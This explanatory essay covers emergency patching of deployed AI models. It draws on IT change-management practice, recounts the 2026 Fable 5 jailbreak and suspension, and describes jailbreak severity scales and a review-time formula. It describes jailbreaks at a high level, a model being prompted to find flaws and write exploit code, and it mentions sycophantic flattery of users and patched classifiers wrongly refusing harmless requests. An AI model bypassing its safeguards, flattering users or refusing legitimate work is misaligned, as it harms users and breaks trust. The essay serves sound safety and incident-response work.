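# Emergency patches to AI models and the safety review they skip

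## What an emergency change is and what a model patch alters

An emergency change is one that reaches a running system before normal review, because waiting would cause serious harm. IT departments have written procedures for such changes. Companies that run AI models face the same problem when a deployed model turns out to do something dangerous and needs a patch. A model patch is any change to a deployed AI system meant to stop a specific failure.

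Suppose on a Friday evening an outside researcher sends a developer a working jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. An engineer has a fix that could go out that night, but the developer's full re-evaluation, all the safety tests and sign-offs it requires before an ordinary release, would take weeks. Someone has to decide before the weekend whether to leave the model vulnerable or release a fix that hardly anyone has tested.

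Something close to this happened on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. It restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The case is unusual because a government forced the suspension, and Anthropic considered the finding minor because other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Still, the two and a half weeks between the suspension and the return give some idea of how long a reviewed fix can take, even with a government and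 a large developer both working on it.

### How IT departments sort and approve changes

Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. Departments that follow it sort changes into three classes, and Metro State University's *Change Enablement* gives a current version of them. A standard change is routine, low-risk and approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment, approval and place in the schedule. An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible, to end a major incident or install a critical security patch, so staff speed up the assessment and leave the documentation and full review until afterwards.

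Traditionally, a committee of managers and technical experts called the change advisory board has decided on normal changes of any size. At Virginia Commonwealth University, the board meets on Mondays and Thursdays. VCU Technology Services' *Change Management System Process Guide* (2016) lists the waiting times. The person requesting a change fills in a points table that covers, among other things, how many steps the change takes, whether anyone has tried it on a test system, and how long it would take to back out. A score above 45 puts the change in the highest of four levels, and the request must then come in at least twenty business days before the planned date. An emergency change can go ahead as soon as it is approved.

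A smaller body, the emergency change advisory board, meets on request to handle emergencies. The usual sequence is a request, a quick approval, the release, a written record and a review. Universities' published procedures differ on the order of these steps and on how many people must agree.

VCU lets staff make an emergency change before entering it in its system. The requester has one business day after finishing the change to complete the documentation, so a change made late on a Friday could go unrecorded until Monday. The emergency board, chaired by the chief information officer and the chief of staff, must approve changes with a high impact on services. Other changes need only one approver, and the requester and that approver decide together whether a change is high-impact.

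Under the University of Central Florida's procedure (UCF IT 2016, last revised in 2023), the person responsible for the change first files a record, then gets a manager's approval, sets up an online meeting and keeps contacting board members until at least two answer. Only then does the board approve or reject the change. After hours, the manager on duty may approve an emergency change alone "if comfortable", so one person would make the decision in the Friday example. The University of Adelaide's *Emergency Change Management Process* is stricter than either. Staff log the request, a change team checks it for accuracy, and the full board then assesses it by email or in a meeting. The manager lets the change go ahead only after settling any concerns the board members raise.

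Filing the request before the change matters because it preserves what the requester claimed at the time, including why the change could not wait. Someone who writes the record afterward already knows how the change turned out and may have reasons to describe it favorably.

VCU and Adelaide also require a review after release, while the Central Florida procedure ends with the decision to approve or reject. VCU's board examines the reason for the emergency and how to prevent a repeat. When this post-hoc review covers a model patch, the reviewers must also decide whether to keep, replace or revert the patch.

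### Why ITIL dropped the board as the default

Axelos, the publisher of ITIL 4, stopped treating boards as the normal way to approve a change. It writes in its practice guide that they "often become bottlenecks for the organization's value streams". Joe the IT Guy quotes this passage with approval in *Emergency Changes*, and adds that the emergency board had often been a rubber stamp and that the new guidance does not mention it. Under that guidance, a "change authority" is the person or group who can approve a given type of change. This can be a board or a colleague who reviews the work, and some organisations let automated tests do part of the job.

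In *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement*, Karu (2023), who worked on that year's revision of the ITIL practices, attributed the shift to speed, arguing that IT changes that once took weeks or months now take seconds, hours or days. Karu also argued that many advisory boards had wrongly started approving changes. A new edition of ITIL has since come out. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained*, the management practices keep their names, and revised guides are due in the second half of 2026.

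The evidence on approval boards is mostly unfavourable. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found no link between formal outside approval and fewer failed changes. Its *Streamlining change approval* explains that slow approval leads teams to release their work in larger, riskier batches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Its *Implementing technology change* reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected none that year. However, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. This finding and DORA's are both correlations, and they are compatible if a settled process helps, whether or not it includes a committee's approval.

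Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total in the same data. Surprisingly, only about 1.5% of them caused a new incident, against 1.6% for changes of all types. The FCA suggested that an incident was often already open for the problem in question, so staff may not have logged another. Firms also disagreed about what counted as an emergency, and some classed almost 20% of their changes that way. The figure is therefore weak evidence that fast changes are safe. It also concerns ordinary software, where a fault tends to be noticed because it stops something from working.

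DORA would prefer that organisations not need a separate emergency route, the approved procedure by which emergency changes reach production. It advises making the regular process quick and reliable enough to handle emergencies too, with peer review and automated tests. This would only partly help an AI developer. A university that abolished its board would save the days spent waiting for a meeting, but in the Friday example testing takes up most of the weeks, and it would take just as long if nobody had to approve anything.

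### What a model patch can touch

ITIL 4 defines a change broadly. Adding, modifying or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services" counts as one, in the wording that AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* reproduces. This settles a question that could otherwise cause trouble. VCU exempts edits to the content of its website from its procedure, and an AI team might be tempted to treat a few lines of text given to a model in the same way. Under the ITIL definition those lines are a change like any other. A patch can alter five parts of a deployed system:

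- The weights are the numbers, set in training, from which the model computes its answers. A developer who retrains the model and swaps one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) for another may change its behaviour on any subject.
- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model ahead of each conversation. Editing it shifts the model's answers in every conversation that starts with it, while the weights stay as they were.
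- Safety classifiers are smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. A new or retrained classifier changes which requests get an answer.
- Routing is the set of rules that send each request to one model or another, so a change of rule means that a different model replies.
- Access covers who may use the system and which features they have, and restricting it takes the behaviour away from some users or from all of them.

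Anthropic made three emergency changes to Fable 5. It first cut off access by switching the model off. It then trained a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*). Lacsina writes in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. Users would still have noticed a difference, because the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging.

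### What full re-evaluation consists of

Developers do not all run the same tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the more detailed public descriptions of a developer's testing. It describes how the company checked new versions of the models in ChatGPT at the time.

In that account, staff begin with offline tests. They run the candidate model on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, and use the scores to estimate how useful it will be. Company experts also talk to the model at length to catch what the scores don't show. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and concedes that they involve judgment and taste.

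OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a release. In 2025 they mostly covered the harm a malicious user could do with the model and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as conversations about suicide. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to hold back a release.

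OpenAI gives potential frontier models, those near the limit of what AI can do, a further check for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It reserves red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weak points, for frontier models and products that introduce new risks. A minor update could therefore pass the whole process without red teaming.

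The last step is a trial on a small share of users, in which the company compares how they rate and use the old and new versions.

OpenAI gives no durations. The best indication of the time involved comes from Fable 5. Anthropic says that outside organisations, government bodies and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The replacement safeguards also had outside testing. The Miami Herald reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined them before the restrictions were lifted.

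### Why a model patch is harder to check than a code patch

A programmer who fixes a bug can show a colleague the lines that changed. The colleague reads them, works out which parts of the program use them and judges what the change will do. The peer review that DORA recommends depends on having those lines to read, though reviewers still miss things, as the incident figures from British finance show.

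Retraining a model can change a vast number of its weights slightly, and no single weight stands for "refuses to write malware". The developer does not write the new behaviour down anywhere. In the training OpenAI describes, the company chooses example answers and reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely in future, and the combination produces the behaviour. A reviewer can inspect the examples and signals and still be wrong about how the model will behave. OpenAI was wrong about an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, when several changes that had each looked beneficial alone appear to have made the model flatter its users when combined.

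Anyone can read an edit to the system prompt, since it is in plain English, but a reviewer can't tell from the text how the model will respond to it across millions of conversations on other subjects. Likewise, a classifier's purpose fits in a line, but someone has to run harmless requests through it to find out how many it wrongly blocks. Switching a model off is the only patch whose direct effect is clear from the change itself, though customers still lose whatever they were using the model for.

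So the only way to find out what most patches do is to run the patched system and look at its answers. Testing the reported jailbreak is quick and shows whether the patch stops it, but not whether the patch changed how the model handles other subjects. A model that has become worse at handling a conversation about suicide will still answer fluently, and no error message will alert anyone.

The developer therefore has to weigh two risks on Friday evening. If it waits for a review, people who have the jailbreak can use it, and more people may get it over the weekend. If it releases the fix unreviewed, the fix may fail or break a working safeguard because someone in a hurry made a mistake. The fix may also be deliberately harmful, if an insider has found that calling a change urgent is the easiest way to get it into production unread.

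## Judging how urgent a reported failure is

On Friday evening, the developer must first decide whether the report justifies the emergency route. Anthropic expects outsiders to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some harmful ones. A developer that treated each of them as an emergency would constantly ship unreviewed patches. So before choosing a route, staff have to reproduce the failure, find out what attackers could already do without it, and score how serious it is.

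### Getting the report to someone who can act on it

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher, emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful requests. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tell this story in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and survey the main developers' reporting channels. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings to graders whose criteria are private. Google DeepMind,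 Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no space to describe a method and no sign that anyone has read the complaint.

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, though the company doesn't pay. Anthropic set it up after the US government's action against Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure is why it is so much better than the channel for weapons. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. In an emergency, the hours a report goes unread use up the developer's time to respond, just as testing does.

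The two authors want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them to a common standard and alert every affected developer. Software security has had something similar since 1988. They argue that a developer has a reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low grades, because it likes to advertise how well those models resist attack. Their evidence is largely their own experience of reporting, which shows that reports can go astray but not how often.

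### Reproducing the failure and comparing it with other models

Staff next try to reproduce the failure. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that two US agencies reproduce each reported attack and its variants, then try them on models from across the industry. A developer can follow the same order. Variants are important because a prompt that fails when copied exactly may work with a few words changed, and attackers will soon get around a patch that stops only the original wording.

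Running the technique on other companies' models shows who else needs a warning. Staff should also give those models the same task without the jailbreak. If a widely available model does the task when asked directly, the jailbreak gives attackers little they didn't already have.

This comparison gets harder when rival models have weak safeguards. In July 2026 the testing organisation FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, measured what it would cost an attacker to break four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. A developer could reason that a capability is "already available" because an attacker can get it by jailbreaking a competitor. If every company reasoned that way, the least protected model would set the standard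 for the others.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for turning these findings into a rating, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to its strongest cyber models. Staff score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already to hand. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to sort through it.
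- Breadth of capability gain is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

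The sum of the four scores gives a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a well-known attack on databases) taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

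Staff may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several grounds for raising it: a single output may be dangerous enough to require a response, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; there may be no fix in the near term; or the jailbreak may combine with other open findings into something worse. The rule doesn't prevent low scores on the axes themselves, which a developer grading its own product would be tempted to give. It also lets people argue for moving a report into the emergency route, so the written record should include the reason for any increase.

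Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the severity is lower today because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

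### Scoring an invented report

Suppose the technique in the Friday report makes the model search for software flaws that its safeguards should stop it from seeking. For simplicity, all four axes run from 0 to 4. The marks and resulting levels are invented.

Staff reproduce the failure and give the same task to other public models, which find about half of the flaws. A security specialist says the remaining half would have saved her several days' work, so capability gain gets a 3. The technique works on two of the five kinds of flaw that staff try, so breadth gets a 2. It worked on the second attempt and took no special skill, so ease of weaponization gets a 3. The researcher spent months finding the technique and has told nobody else, so discoverability gets a 0. The total is 8 out of 16. Suppose that corresponds to CJS-2, medium.

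If the engineers had known of no fix, they could have raised the level for that reason. They have one, so the rating stays at medium and the report can probably wait for an ordinary review. On Saturday morning, somebody posts the technique online. Discoverability goes from 0 to 4, the total becomes 12, and the rating might now be high. The score rose even though the model has not changed since Friday, so whoever is on call has to score the report again when circumstances change.

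The example also shows a weakness in adding up the marks. A secret technique that scored 4 on each of the first three axes would also total 12, as would a public trick that scored 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 4 on the other two axes. The secret technique could do far more damage if it leaked, while the public trick helps many people do slightly more than they could before. Staff can raise the secret technique's rating but cannot lower the public trick's.

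Anthropic says it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Few reports will be that clear. For the lower severity levels, a developer has to decide in advance which ones qualify for an emergency patch, and that depends on how much harm a delay could cause.

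### Other severity scales

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, before Anthropic's detailed draft came out. They partly overlap with the CJS axes.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger added by the model's output | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests on which the technique works | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
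| Length and autonomy of the work affected | No separate axis | Depth |
| How many people can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth describes whether a jailbreak works only for a single question and answer or keeps working through a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth helps in judging urgency because a shallow jailbreak may later be extended. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to longer autonomous work within days. A developer that scored only the first version would have underestimated the urgency. The CNAS version of universality also covers different subjects, from hacking to biological weapons, whereas the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks.

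An older score leads to different priorities. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, which assesses jailbreak submissions, gives 40% of the weight to the share of tested developers and models on which a technique works, so a jailbreak that defeats everyone's safeguards scores higher. That suits an organisation deciding whom to warn, but a developer deciding whether to rush out a patch is more interested in what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that they couldn't do already.

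In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for rating attempts to get past cyber safeguards, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and likens it to CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws.

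These scales are designed for failures that involve an attacker. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, nobody had to discover a technique to trigger the behavior, and the people at risk were ordinary customers. A developer would need other measures for such a failure, starting with how many users it reaches and how badly it could hurt them.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic and CNAS had not yet published their scales when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls the safety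 margin.

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5. They found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him.

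White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The export control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and by 10pm the company had switched both models off for everyone.

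Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and about what had happened on Friday. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks thought it hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. Administration officials also said that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround that opened the model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's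 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call had contained no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

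Anthropic later tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. These results are the most specific public evidence about severity, and because Anthropic named the models, anyone with the report could repeat the tests. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result. Its first public statement also mentioned only that the model had found known flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account. Testing Amazon's findings also would not reveal whether the other five companies had found something broader.

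The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, while Anthropic was widening access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through review by other agencies and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

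On the CJS scale, the dispute would have depended largely on capability gain. The score would have been 0, and the level CJS-0, if weaker models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, and near the top if the jailbreak gave the public the full abilities of Mythos. A shared scale would not have made the two sides agree, but they would have known what to test. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the rule that a zero for capability gain ends the scoring favours Anthropic's position. But CNAS had already put capabilities that are available elsewhere at the low end of its own danger axis.

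Without such a test, people outside the company decided how urgent the failure was. A finding that Anthropic considered routine led to a 90-minute ultimatum a day after an executive mentioned it to officials. Any developer could receive a similar call, and it will be able to answer better if it has already reproduced the failure and compared it with how other models behave.

### Checking the fix

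Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. Ten days later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic committed to steps including reporting malicious activity to the government. He kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

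Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The company says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the Commerce Department had considered too weak two weeks earlier, though strong safeguards can still have one gap.

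Anthropic admitted that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests but gave no figure. That figure would have been harder to produce than the 99%. Staff can run a known technique many times and count the failures, but to measure the side effects, they need a fair sample of everything else people ask the model, and someone has to decide which blocked requests were harmless.

After the model's return, some users complained that it was refusing basic biology questions and restricting their coding work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had said about the patch. The biology complaints are harder to explain, since the new classifier was meant to block cyberattacks and Fable 5 had blocked some biology requests since its release. A user who gets a refusal can't tell which safeguard caused it, or whether the model would have answered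 the same question in June.

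## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of an unreviewed fix

To decide how long to test a fix before releasing it, staff need rough estimates of the harm the jailbreak does while they test and the risk that the fix will fail to stop the fault or introduce a new one. A severity score does not settle the question, but with these estimates staff can work out when more testing stops being worth the delay.

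### The formula

If a developer reviews a fix for t days and then releases it, the expected loss is

L(t) = (1 − c)·h·t + p·e^(−kt)·D

- h is the harm that the original failure does per day.
- c is the share of that harm stopped by containment, a temporary restriction such as switching off a feature.
- p is the chance that the fix is bad if nobody reviews it.
- k is how fast review finds faults. At k = 0.5, reviewers have a 39% chance each day of finding a fault they have so far missed, and they find half of all faults within 1.4 days.
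- D is the damage that a bad fix does once it is live.

Waiting one more day costs (1 − c)·h, the harm that containment doesn't stop. In return, review removes expected damage at a rate of k·p·e^(−kt)·D per day. That benefit is largest at the start and shrinks as reviewers run out of faults to find. The developer should release the fix when the two are equal, and solving for t gives the best review time:

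t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·D / ((1 − c)·h))

The fraction inside the logarithm divides what review saves per day at the very start by what waiting costs per day. If it is below 1, waiting costs more than it saves from the first hour, and the balance only gets worse after that. The developer should then ship the fix at once. (The logarithm is negative in this case, which would put the best release date before the fix existed.)

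### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, an unreviewed fix has a 15% chance of being bad, a bad fix does 400 units of damage, k is 0.5 and there is no containment. The fraction is 0.5 × 0.15 × 400 / 10 = 3, and the best review time is 2.2 days. The expected loss is then about 42, of which 22 comes from waiting and 20 from the remaining 5% chance that the fix is bad. The expected loss would be 60 with immediate release and 140 with a two-week wait for a full re-evaluation, almost all of the 140 from the open jailbreak.

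| Situation | Best review time | Expected loss | Loss if released at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 2.2 days | 42 | 60 |
| Containment stops 90% of the harm | 6.8 days | 9 | 60 |
| Staged release cuts D to 40 | 0 days | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 2.2 days | 4 | 6 |

Containment reduces the harm from waiting, so reviewers get most of a week. A staged release, which starts with a small share of traffic, instead limits the damage a bad fix can do, so there is less reason to wait. The figure of 6 for a staged release is somewhat too low, because users who don't yet have the fix are still exposed. If widening the release took a day and half the traffic was unprotected on average, that would add 5 units, for a total of 11, which is still far below 42.

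Of the five inputs, k is probably the hardest to estimate, but a developer can set an upper limit on the wait without it, because very fast reviewers finish early and very slow ones aren't worth waiting for. For any k, the best review time is at most p·D / (2.72·(1 − c)·h), where 2.72 approximates e. In the example, the limit is 2.2 days without containment and 22 days with it. So with these numbers, leaving the jailbreak open for a review lasting weeks wouldn't be justified, however good the reviewers were.

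### How often software fixes go wrong

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) calculated when to install a patch by comparing the cost of installing a faulty one with the cost of a break-in. They advised installing the patch as soon as the first cost falls to the level of the second.

That rule can mislead, because the sum of the curves isn't always lowest where they cross. In the basic example, they cross at 2.1 days, close to the best time. With D cut to 40, they cross after about half a day, and waiting that long would give a sum of 9.5 instead of 6.

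To find out how often patches fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public list of software vulnerabilities. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Three of the 19 replacements were also faulty. It took a median of 17.5 days, and in one case 500, for anyone to announce that a patch was bad. The discovery of bad patches slowed after 10 days and again after 30, which suggested waiting for one of those periods before installing a patch. But a revised patch isn't necessarily harmful, and Shostack, who co-wrote the study, said in an email about it, *Microsoft and Security*, that the team hadn't examined how severe the problems were.

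This advice is also harder to apply to AI because a company that runs its own model can't wait for others to test the patch. An administrator who waits 10 days learns from everyone who installed the patch on the first day, and Beattie and colleagues joked that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. At an AI company, customers will find any fault the reviewers miss. Beattie and colleagues also left out the option of switching off a vulnerable service, because they reasoned that anyone who could do without the service probably shouldn't be running it. AI developers can often switch off a single feature, which is why the formula above includes containment.

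In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied a sample of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The figure rose to 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when processes running at the same time interfere with each other. Programmers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. Almost half of the mistakes caused problems such as crashes, corrupted data or security holes, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog summary of the study. It lists among the main causes tight deadlines and a narrow focus on the reported bug by both programmers and testers.

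Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied far more software, covering 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later changes that referred to the same vulnerability or to its original fix. They excluded fixes that programmers had submitted in several parts within a day, which left 440 vulnerabilities, and checked 50 of these by hand. The original fix was incomplete in 26 cases and had introduced a new error in 17, with four cases in both groups. From that sample, they estimated that 7% of all security fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced a new error. Allowing for the overlap, about 11% had at least one of these problems. They consider these figures underestimates because their search missed any correction that didn't mention the vulnerability or the earlier fix.

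In the worked example, the developer should ship at once if p is below 5% and test for 3.2 days if it is 25%. Under those assumptions, the software studies support a wait of a few days at most. They probably understate p, though, because p is the chance that a fix with no review is bad, and many of the fixes in these studies had been through some review. Yin and colleagues mention that reviewers of the incorrect fixes, like the programmers, often didn't know the code well enough. None of the three studies compares rushed fixes with unhurried ones, so they don't show how much difference a few days of review would have made.

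Faults also took a long time to surface once the fix was in use. Li and Paxson found that the median time to a follow-up was 33 days for fixes that broke something and 181.5 days for incomplete ones. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 faulty security fixes to the Linux kernel. Most of the faults took between 50 and 200 days to come to light, and one spelling error went unnoticed for 1,564 days. In some cases the programmer had fixed the reported flaw but missed the same flaw in similar code elsewhere. An AI developer makes much the same mistake when its patch blocks only the wording in the researcher's report.

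Deliberate testing should find faults faster than users encounter them; otherwise there would be little point in waiting for it. In the example, review is worth a delay only if it finds half of all faults within about four days.

The assumption that faults turn up quickly at first and then more slowly has some support. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) found that, across 53 Linux releases, programmers fixed most mistakes in the first few days of work on a release, and fixes then declined roughly exponentially. The best-fitting curve combined two exponentials, so a single value of k is a simplification.

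### Bad fixes in AI models

Nobody appears to have published a bad-fix rate for AI models in commercial use. The closest measurements come from laboratory experiments.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of repairing jailbreaks on four small, openly available models. All four methods adjust the model's internal calculations while it is answering, without changing its weights. For each model, the researchers collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered. For each request, they then wrote 19 variations, including paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. A good patch would make the model refuse the harmful versions and still answer the harmless prompts.

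All 16 combinations of method and model refused more harmful requests than before, but they also refused more harmless prompts, with wrongful refusals rising by 3 to 70 percentage points. If a developer would accept a rise of no more than 10 points, 11 of the 16 would count as bad fixes. That share is far above any in the software studies, but the harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, and ordinary users would run into fewer wrongful refusals.

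An engineer who ran only a standard test on Friday night would have missed much of this damage. One method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the model's score on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam, by only 0.07 points, but raised its refusal rate on the harmless prompts by 26 percentage points.

Other experiments found milder effects. In *Mind the Gaps* (2026), researchers repaired code-writing models one failed problem at a time, 132 times per model and method, and tested each repaired model on 32 other problems. On the large models, their own repair method slightly improved accuracy on those other problems, while the output's measured similarity to the reference answers fell by about 2% at most. Side effects were larger on a small model.

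Patches can also interfere with each other. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes a series of edits to the skills of an AI agent that works on spreadsheets. One edit fixed 57 tasks and broke 21 that had worked before, and another fixed 26 and broke 46. The edits were not aimed at the tasks they broke. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where fixes cause new faults whose own fixes then cause more. A developer that has already rushed out several patches should therefore assume a higher p for the next.

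These experiments show that side effects are common, at least for some methods, but they can't give a value for p. They used small models or narrow tasks, and none studied a new safety classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5.

### Harm that changes or cannot be undone

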